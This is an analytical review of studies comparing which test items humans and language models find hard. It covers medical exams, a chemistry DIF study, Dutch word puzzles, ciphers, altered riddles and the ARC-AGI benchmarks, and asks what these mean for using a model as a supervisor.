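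Outsiders can't directly check whether a closed model was trained on the exam questions, because its developer doesn't disclose the training data. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes the usual substitute, looking for behaviour that suggests memorisation. Its own test gives a model only the answer choices of a medical exam question and checks whether the model can reproduce the question. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gave models the first half of each question and measured how closely their continuation matched the second half. OpenAI's models had a median similarity of only 20–25%, which suggests little word-for-word memorisation. A close match is strong evidence that a model saw the question in training. But a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question, so a poor match is only weak evidence against it.

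Questions written after a model's training avoid this problem. *PersianMedQA* (2025) compared accuracy year by year on Iranian medical residency exams from 2011 to 2024. Models did about as well on the 2023 and 2024 questions as on older ones, although the 2023 and 2024 questions are newer than most of the models' training data. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models do well on medical exams in general. These tests used other questions, so it is still unknown how many of the 667 USMLE items the 21 models had already seen.

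The multiple-choice format may matter more. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), models on average failed to answer expert-level exam questions correctly when the questions were open-ended. Some USMLE items may be trivial for models only because the correct answer is among the options. An AI supervisor judging a free-text diagnosis often has no list of options to choose from.

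### Predictions of student difficulty are a different measure

Most of *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tests how well models predict how difficult items are for students. In these tests, each model saw an item with its correct answer and rated its difficulty. The ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the difficulty measured on students, averaged over all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the stronger GPT-5 reached only 0.34.

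The models' predictions had average correlations with student difficulty of 0.13 on the USMLE, 0.30 on Cambridge reading, 0.29 on SAT reading and writing, and 0.41 on SAT mathematics. The four correlations based on the models' own errors are almost the same and also average 0.28, so the two sets are easy to confuse. The researchers say the error-based difficulties match students even less well than the predictions do, but this is true only compared with the better predictors.

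A strong model's predictions can also underestimate how much students struggle. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found this tendency in GPT-5.4 on a large reading and writing test, and all the models it tested had trouble recognising the hard items.

If a supervisor gave higher difficulty ratings to the items it gets wrong, people could use those ratings to decide which of its judgments to check. The researchers tested this by pairing an item that a model got wrong with one it got right and measuring how often the wrong one had the higher rating. The average was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 67%. They call this a lack of introspection, which goes too far, because the models were estimating difficulty for students and could see the correct answers. A model might do better if it were asked, before seeing the answer, how likely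 it is to be wrong. The result does show that ratings of student difficulty are a poor way to find a model's errors.

### Weaker models and finer measures

If saturation hides an order of difficulty that people and models share, that order should be easier to see when models make more mistakes. Some older results fit this prediction. *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models* tested four early chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 282 questions from basic medical science exams. All four were more likely to get a question right when more students had. For GPT-4, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 57% for each additional 10 percentage points of students who got the question right (95% confidence interval 16% to 113%). *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites another study that found a Spearman correlation of 0.87 between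 item difficulties for GPT-3.5 and for students.

He-Yueya and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested ten open models on mathematics. They chose the subject because models still varied widely in it, which should make item difficulties easier to estimate. The models answered 50 Eedi questions without being told to imitate pupils. The difficulties estimated from their answers still agreed only weakly with those for 11- and 12-year-olds, far below the human ceiling of 0.93. With only ten models, part of the shortfall may again be noise.

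The often-repeated finding that smaller models align better with people than larger ones also comes from He-Yueya and colleagues. The table gives each model's highest alignment across three prompts, at the same randomness setting.

| Model | Eedi mathematics | Children's first words | Duolingo vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
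| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The smaller Llama model did better than the larger one on two of the three sets and worse on the third. GPT-4 was given only one prompt per set because of its cost. More importantly, the prompts told the models to pretend to be particular pupils or learners, and one told them to give a plausible wrong answer if that person would probably struggle. The table therefore measures how well models imitate people. It gives no reason to expect that a small model used as a supervisor, and meant to answer correctly, will make errors on the items people find hard.

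Measuring the probability a model gives to the correct option can also get around saturation, because that probability can differ between two items the model gets right. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models this way, averaging the probability over four orderings of the options, and correlated the results with the share of students who answered each item correctly.

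Agreement was highest on Cambridge reading items for intermediate learners, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. On items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a set of tests for American pupils, most of the significant correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history. Economics and the other history tests showed less agreement, and none of the results depended clearly on model size. In a second comparison, which used success rates predicted from students' IRT parameters, some correlations for fourth-grade history were significantly negative. In those cases, models tended to be more confident of the right answer on items that pupils found harder.

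Säuberli and colleagues suggest that people and models may be more alike in how they read a passage than in how they recall facts. The low USMLE correlation fits this idea, though the USMLE is also the most saturated of the four exams. Many of the history and economics items originally contained pictures. The researchers replaced these with descriptions, which may have made the items harder or easier for the models but not for pupils.

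The negative correlations are the best evidence in these exam studies that the order of difficulty can differ for people and models, since they don't depend on counting rare mistakes. But they come from small groups of items and from models that had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. They also concern confidence, and a model can be less sure about an easy item and still get it right, so they don't contradict the near-zero brittleness rates. Säuberli and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were much more similar to each other than to students' results. A second model is therefore a poor substitute for a human check if the aim is to catch errors that the first model makes and people don't.

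### Dutch word puzzles

All of these exams except the vocabulary sets are multiple choice, and strong models now get most of their items right. A newer test, from *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), avoids both problems. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word, and the solver has to produce the word without any options. One puzzle refers to a football coach, an egg-based drink and a profession. The answer is "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, the drink's name and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

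Nine native speakers attempted the 200 test puzzles. Two attempted the whole set and the other seven divided it among themselves, so each puzzle received three answers. Overall, 54% of the answers were correct. The researchers grouped the puzzles by how many of the three answers were correct and calculated each model's accuracy in each group, averaged over all six orders of the clues.

| Model | No person correct (43 puzzles) | One correct (47) | Two correct (53) | All three correct (57) |
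|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people had missed, which is the same one-way divergence as on the exams. But the puzzles that were hard for people were also harder for Sol. It solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three people had solved, and the ones all three had missed account for about half of its errors. The pattern is much less regular among the weakest models because they fail nearly every puzzle.

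The 43 missed puzzles aren't all beyond people's ability. If every attempt at every puzzle had a 54% chance of success, luck alone would have put about 19 of the 200 in this group. People also often gave up rather than answering wrongly. Van Noord and Voors examined one person who attempted the full set and found that 47 of the 79 answers initially marked wrong were blank. Sol can generate and check many more candidate words than a volunteer is likely to try. Without reasoning, its accuracy on the missed puzzles fell to 46.5%.

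Exposure is a concern here too, because the clues come from Dutch Wikipedia, although the researchers rewrote them by hand. A simple search program that compared the clues with Wikipedia's descriptions of 2,087 candidate words solved 69% of the puzzles, more than people did. Van Noord and Voors argue that exposure can't be enough to solve the task, since no open model they tested reached 40%. That is a good argument about those models, but a much stronger model may remember more of Wikipedia and use it better.

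The words themselves plausibly explain the agreement between people and models. Answers that are common in Dutch newspapers were easier for both, as were words with more entries on their Wikipedia disambiguation page. Even so, models solved the puzzles that people find easy much less reliably than they solve easy exam items. Gemma 3 27B, the best open model in the study, failed 44% of the puzzles that all three people had solved.

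## A chemistry test on which students and chatbots miss different items

The large exams had hardly any items that students found easy and most models got wrong. A shorter test in high-school chemistry has a larger share of such items. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compares students with chatbots on two multiple-choice tests. The first is the chemistry test, a 22-item diagnostic that 931 students took to prepare for their school-leaving exam in the subject. The second is the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took. Both contain figures and formulas.

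The researchers used an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They attached each test as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers and repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions. A skipped item counted as wrong.

### How the DIF test works

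A DIF analysis compares test takers of equal ability, so the researchers first needed a measure of ability. They used the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on all items except the one being studied. For item 6, that means the other 21 items. Leaving out item 6 keeps the answer to it from affecting the ability estimate. The researchers also dropped students whose scores fell outside the range of the chatbots' scores.

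They then applied two methods. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test takers into up to four bands by rest score, compares students' and chatbots' odds of a correct answer within each band, and combines the bands into one odds ratio. It flags an item if the ratio is statistically significant and differs from 1 by a factor of at least 1.5. The other method, logistic regression, uses the rest score directly instead of bands:

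log-odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1 × rest score + b2 × group + b3 × rest score × group

Group is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If b2 and b3 are both 0, only ability matters and the item has no DIF. If b2 is -2 and b3 is 0, a chatbot's log-odds of answering correctly are 2 lower than those of a student with the same rest score, so when the student has an 88% chance of getting the item right, the chatbot has a 50% chance. If b3 is not 0, the gap between students and chatbots changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item if the group terms improved the fit significantly and by more than a set minimum.

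Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test to see how often the methods raise false alarms. They repeated the analysis 50 times per exam with 60 randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots. Both groups were then students, so any flag was a false alarm. Mantel-Haenszel flagged most items at least once, but none in more than 10% of the repetitions. Logistic regression raised no false alarms on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 in 8 to 11 of the 50 repetitions each. Students who did well on the rest of the test were barely more likely than other students to get these three items right, so the researchers recommend using logistic regression after removing such items.

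The placebo test can't show how often the quirks of just six chatbots would produce a flag, because 20 runs of one chatbot are not independent examinees the way 20 students are.

### The items that differ

Logistic regression flagged ten of the 40 entrance exam items and ten of the 22 chemistry items. The table leaves out chemistry item 5, which had too many false alarms. Two subject experts, one of whom leads the national team that analyses the school-leaving exam, described what most of the flagged chemistry items require.

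| Item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What the item requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | interpreting diagrams of solutions |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | interpreting diagrams of solutions |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | using a ratio of gas volumes as a ratio of amounts |
| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | no description |
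| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | tracking concentration through several changes to a solution |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | assigning oxidation states |

Students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%, so a difference in overall skill can't explain gaps of this size. Across all 22 items, the Spearman correlation between the two groups' success rates is only about 0.04, though with so few items the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.45.

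On 18 of the 22 items, most students answered correctly, but most of the chatbot runs were wrong on four of those (6, 14, 15 and 22). Most of the runs were right on the four items that most students got wrong. The analysis of the large exams used a stricter standard and looked only at the easiest third of items. By that standard, chatbot failures on items that are easy for people are rarer here. Among the seven items that students found easiest, item 6 is the only one that more than half of the runs got wrong.

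The paper's two tables of flagged items disagree about which group each item favours. Both methods flagged the same 20 items across the two exams, and each item favours chatbots in one table and students in the other. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between the methods, but the Mantel-Haenszel table more likely has its signs reversed. The eight chemistry items it lists as favouring chatbots are exactly the eight on which students had the higher success rate. The groups' averages are so close that matching on ability could hardly reverse a gap as large as the 44 points on item 6. The regression results and the experts' account both agree with the raw percentages.

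Students and chatbots can also perform differently on unflagged items. Neither method flagged item 20, although every chatbot run solved it, compared with 55.2% of students. When one group never fails, its odds of success are infinite, which may have prevented both methods from giving a usable estimate.

### The experts' explanation

According to the experts, the chatbots did well on items where a formal rule gives the answer and a common misconception misleads students, such as the belief that salt separates into atoms when it dissolves. The chatbots did badly on items that depend on a picture, on what the wording implies, or on a long calculation. Item 15, for example, includes the remark that the gas volumes were measured under the same conditions, which implies that their ratio equals the ratio of amounts. Item 14 gives the volume of one mole of gas, and the solver has to notice that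 this doesn't apply to the liquids in the reaction.

These explanations are plausible but weakly tested. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they analysed it, and they didn't compare the flagged items with unflagged ones. Item 16 also has several steps, but the chatbots got it right 91.7% of the time, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. The chatbots returned only lists of answers, which don't show where they went wrong. Some failures may have come from reading a PDF with figures and have little to do with chemistry.

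### Whether the newest chatbots still show the effect

Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled results from the older and newer chatbots, although the newer ones scored much higher. They checked their method on the older chatbots alone but did not report separate results for the newer ones. The 47.9% on item 6 could therefore come from the three older chatbots always failing it and the three newer ones almost always solving it.

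If each generation of chatbots supplied half of the runs, the pooled figures limit how well the newer ones can have done. Even if the older chatbots never solved item 22, the newer ones solved it at most 48% of the time, well below the students' 65.8%. On item 15 the limit is 73%, against 78.3% for students, although a slightly uneven split of runs could remove that difference. On items 6, 7 and 14, the newer chatbots may have done as well as students or better.

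A physics study gives more direct evidence about two of the newer chatbots. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on 21 questions about relative motion that had never been online. They submitted each question as a separate screenshot, 30 times per model, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students in Italy. The students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

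One question shows a boat passing a bridge while a drone flies straight across the river, and asks how fast the drone moves relative to the boat. It moves faster relative to the boat than to the bridge, because the boat and drone are travelling at right angles. About 84% of students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times, always answering that it depends on the actual speeds. It described the drone's path as running partly along the river, which would have made its answer correct. Gemini 3 Pro was right 40% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, so not all new models share this failure.

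The researchers had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode in the main test. Switching it on raised the model's average to 85–86% and fixed most of its physics mistakes. For example, its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a question about a pendulum in free fall, but stayed near zero on the drone question. This suggests that more reasoning doesn't help a model that has misread the picture.

Another apparent failure came largely from a translation. The English version of one question used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 got it wrong 97% of the time. Students read the original Italian, which doesn't carry that meaning, and 87% of them got the question right. After Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 80%. A gap between people and models is hard to interpret unless both groups read equivalent text.

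Models do much worse on some tasks that need careful looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is a benchmark of 85 visual items, including ones that ask how many regions or connected shapes an image contains. Three people averaged 96.1% on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The tasks are specialised and have only five items each, so the scores don't indicate how often a model misreads an ordinary exam figure. But they show that, as late as July 2026, strong models could fail most items of a kind that people find easy.

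### Improbable answers

Models also fail on easy tasks that involve only text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these failures to how language models learn, which is mostly by predicting the next word in internet text. The researchers therefore expected a model to do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if a fixed rule determines that answer.

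They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but 13% when it was a jumble of less likely words. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. Rare versions of a task were also harder than common ones. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% when asked for a rare variant.

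McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of unlikely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Only one answer fits a coded message, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a model estimates that factor imperfectly and gives wrong answers some probability. If, by the model's estimate, the correct decoding fits the message ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is fifty times more likely as English text, the model will favor the wrong one by five to one. The researchers claim only that a system trained to predict text should tend to behave as if it performed this calculation, not that it literally does.

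They infer that such items are equally hard for people from the procedure, which is the same for every message, rather than from measurements of human difficulty. But people may also find ordinary sentences easier to decode, because they can guess a half-finished word from its context. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that likely answers are easier for models, but weaker evidence that people and models differ.

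Models read text in chunks of several letters, which could also make ciphers hard for them. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spelled more than 99% of 1,000 test words correctly, so they had information about individual letters, though models can still find it difficult to use. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave models five attempts at each counting problem. In short paragraphs, GPT-4o counted a given word correctly in every problem but a given letter in only 15% of them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 succeeded every time at both.

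### What reasoning changes

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which should help them follow a rule. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier experiments with a preview version of o1. The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But on ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

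Rare tasks were still harder for o1, though its accuracy on the easiest items didn't show this. When every word in a list started with "i", which makes sorting harder, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for acronyms made from the second letters of words than for ordinary ones, despite getting nearly all of both right. The amount of reasoning can therefore reveal differences in difficulty between items that a model nearly always gets right, where error rates can't.

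A model that writes out its reasoning may not follow the rule as a careful person would. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) compared models' accuracy on ciphers that shift letters by different numbers of places. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as expected if each one-place move is a step that can go wrong. It rose again from 20 to 25, where moving forward through the alphabet is the shorter route. It also jumped at 13, which takes the most steps even by the shorter route but is the most common shift on the internet. The models seemed to combine error-prone steps with memory, and they also did better when the correct answer was a likely one.

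### Easy items that resemble famous ones

A model that remembers a well-known problem may do badly on an easier problem that looks like it. Malek and colleagues took 97 famous puzzles and changed them slightly so that the answers became common sense. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The answer is no, but it becomes yes if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, because each purple one can then meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

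Every model did worse on the easier versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and the reasoning models fell too, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers then gave 64 of the easier puzzles new settings but kept the logic the same, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. All the models improved, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%, so the easier puzzles' resemblance to the originals had caused at least some of the errors. The effect on o3 was small, and it had scored about the same on the easier versions of these 64 puzzles (75%) as on the originals (73%).

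Malek and colleagues relied on their own judgment that the altered puzzles were easy. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the reader only has to count the days. The researchers altered 30 riddles in this way.

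| | People | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Original riddles | 50.5% | 84.9% |
| Versions without the trick | 80.5% | 50.7% |

This experiment measured human difficulty and found both items that are harder for people and items that are harder for models. In 90.8% of the cases where models got the trick-free version of a riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick. Memorisation seems to be a large part of the reason. To measure it, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its trick-free version. An AI supervisor could similarly mark a correct answer to a slightly changed textbook problem wrong because it differs from the well-known answer to the original.

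None of the nine models used a reasoning mode, so the result probably overstates how often they would fail with reasoning on. Even without it, their performance varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle, and its score fell the least on the trick-free versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops.

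## ARC-AGI puzzles chosen because people can solve them

Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles were easy for people, and models without a reasoning mode still solved about half of them. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation has produced a much wider gap between people and models with its ARC-AGI puzzles (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation intends every version of the puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

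Each task in the first two versions shows usually two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task from ARC-AGI-2, the version released in 2025, some coloured rectangles have holes and serve as a key. A shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and what an object is.

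### What "solvable by people" meant for ARC-AGI-2

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 people, who received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. A task passed if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, and for these, one correct grid was enough to pass. On average, nine or ten people attempted each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*.

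At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported a human "panel" score of 100%, which counts a task as solved if at least two people solved it, and an average individual score of 60%. The panel score would be close to 100% even if the tasks had not been selected. If nine people each had a 60% chance of solving every task, 99.6% of the tasks would be solved by at least two of them. A model takes the test alone, so the 60% average is the fairer comparison.

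Chollet and colleagues give somewhat higher averages for the final tasks. People solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by task. But a task that only two out of ten people solved could still pass, even though it is not easy for people.

The designers also aimed to make the puzzles hard for machines. They removed every task that a program had solved in a 2020 contest and wrote new ones around weaknesses they had seen in reasoning models, such as treating a symbol as a mere pattern. The table compares the new set with ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version. The model in the table is OpenAI's o3 at medium reasoning effort, tested by May 2025.

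| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3 | 53.0% | 3.0% |

In logits, the drop is about 0.2 for people and 3.6 for o3. Even o3's score of 3.0% may be luck, since Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful.

The human scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are less comparable than they look. The ARC-AGI-1 score seems to come from an independent study of 1,729 online crowd workers, cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, so different people took the two tests. People also took longer on the newer tasks, averaging about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version. The newer tasks were therefore harder for people too, although their accuracy hardly shows it. This added difficulty can't explain why o3 lost nearly all of its score.

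### ARC-AGI-3 and its 100% human score

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small turn-based games, called environments. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each environment has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

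ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each environment and kept it if at least two of them completed every level. This is a low bar, because an environment that only one person in ten could complete would have a 26% chance of passing with ten testers.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public environments. All ten players completed one environment, r11l, but only two of 14 completed another, bp35. Players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only six environments were completed by more than half of the players who tried them. By that standard, most of the public environments are not easy for people, even though the designers meant them to be easier than the 110 private ones.

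However, completing a whole environment within the 20 to 30 minutes allowed is a strict test. On bp35, each of the ten best players finished at least six of the nine levels. If each level counted as an item, many more items would be human-easy.

The scoring formula treats human performance as 100% by definition. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

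where "human actions" is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels it doesn't complete count as zero, and later levels have more weight. The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, so the 100% isn't the average score of the test takers.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that was bound to produce such a gap. That is a fair criticism of the 100% figure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public environments. OpenAI benefits from a lower human figure, but its estimate is plausible given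 that only 42% of attempts succeeded. The models' scores at release were still extremely low compared with 48%.

Under this formula, a model could complete every level and still score 25% if it always took twice as many actions as people did, so its score is not one minus its error rate.

### How quickly the gap closed

The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that the next year's winner scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures. The contest entries ran without internet access, so their scores are not directly comparable with o3's 3.0%, but by 2026 machines could clearly solve most of the tasks.

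Model scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose within months. ARC Prize (2026) claimed at launch that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. A later change to the scoring raised results slightly. The table lists scores on the semi-private environments, which ARC Prize keeps off the public site. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, while the other setup uses memory features built by the model's developer. The Claude Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's own test, and Faisal reported the December results.

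| Date | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

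By September the gap had arguably reversed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its developer's memory features, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Less than six months earlier, the best model had scored close to zero. Astra completed nearly everything, whereas most human attempts at the easier public environments had failed. People had a time limit and a single attempt, so this doesn't prove that the puzzles are inherently easier for Astra, but it is no longer reasonable to call them hard for models in general.

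Models may have closed the gap partly by practising on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' training data, by accident or design, included large numbers of tasks like those in the first two versions. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private environments of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. If practice closed the gap, models may still fail other items that are easy for people but that nobody has trained them on.

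ARC Prize plans a fourth version of ARC-AGI for early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require new ideas. It is unclear whether most people would find such tasks easy.

### How the software around a model changes difficulty

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need in later turns. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and summarises the history when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores at four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

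| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. More reasoning didn't consistently help in the Standard harness, where low effort scored worse than none.

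OpenAI had already explained the likely cause in July, after studying GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Much of the puzzles' apparent difficulty had come from the loss of earlier reasoning and messages, a handicap the human players didn't have.

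A harness can also change which items are hard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from Duke University that lets the model run code to search its own history. With the harness, the model's score on a variant of the environment tr87 rose from 0.0% to 97.1%, but its score on bp35 stayed at 0.0%. ARC Prize chose these two as extreme examples, but they show that changing the harness doesn't make all items easier by the same amount. In item response theory terms, one model can show DIF between two setups.

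ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup to prefer. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should cope with the minimal interface, which also allows a fair comparison between developers. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings of its own products. The best setup for finding out where an AI supervisor will fail is the one it will work in. If it will judge each answer with no memory of the others, a test that lets it keep notes across many answers may overstate its reliability.

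Confusing the two setups can also exaggerate progress. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

A list of items that are hard for models therefore needs a date, the model's name and the setup, including the reasoning effort. This also applies to the difficulties Kordi and colleagues fitted, which describe the leaderboard's open models running on its software. An accurate list from March 2026 would have placed nearly every ARC-AGI-3 environment among the hardest items for any model. By September, someone using that list to decide which of Astra's answers to check would have checked the wrong ones.

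### How common such items are in ordinary work

ARC Prize chose its puzzles to expose a gap between people and models, so they are weak evidence of how often a model fails easy items in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails one in 1,000 of the tasks that people find easy. A designer who searched through 100,000 such tasks would find about 100 that the model fails, enough for a benchmark on which it scores zero.

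This objection applies differently to ARC-AGI-3, because its designers chose a kind of game rather than picking out rare failures one by one. Their published rules for admitting games concern only people and programs that play at random. Models failed almost everywhere in the benchmark when it came out, so failures were common within this kind of game. But few jobs for an AI supervisor resemble such games. ARC Prize itself says the environments have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

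The four large exams had almost no items that students found easy but most models failed, whereas models failed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 at release. These results are compatible because exam writers choose questions that separate stronger students from weaker ones, while ARC Prize looks for puzzles that separate people from machines. Neither set is a random sample of the work a supervisor would do. To estimate how often a supervisor will fail items that people find easy, its users would have to draw items at random from that work, have people answer them, and count the supervisor's errors on the ones most people got right.

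## People's predictions of difficulty and their checking of model answers

Another way to look for failures on easy items is to write items at every level of difficulty and count a model's errors at each level. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024) to find out whether there is a range of items people consider easy in which either the model makes no errors or people catch the errors it makes. People could leave items in such a range to a model with little risk.

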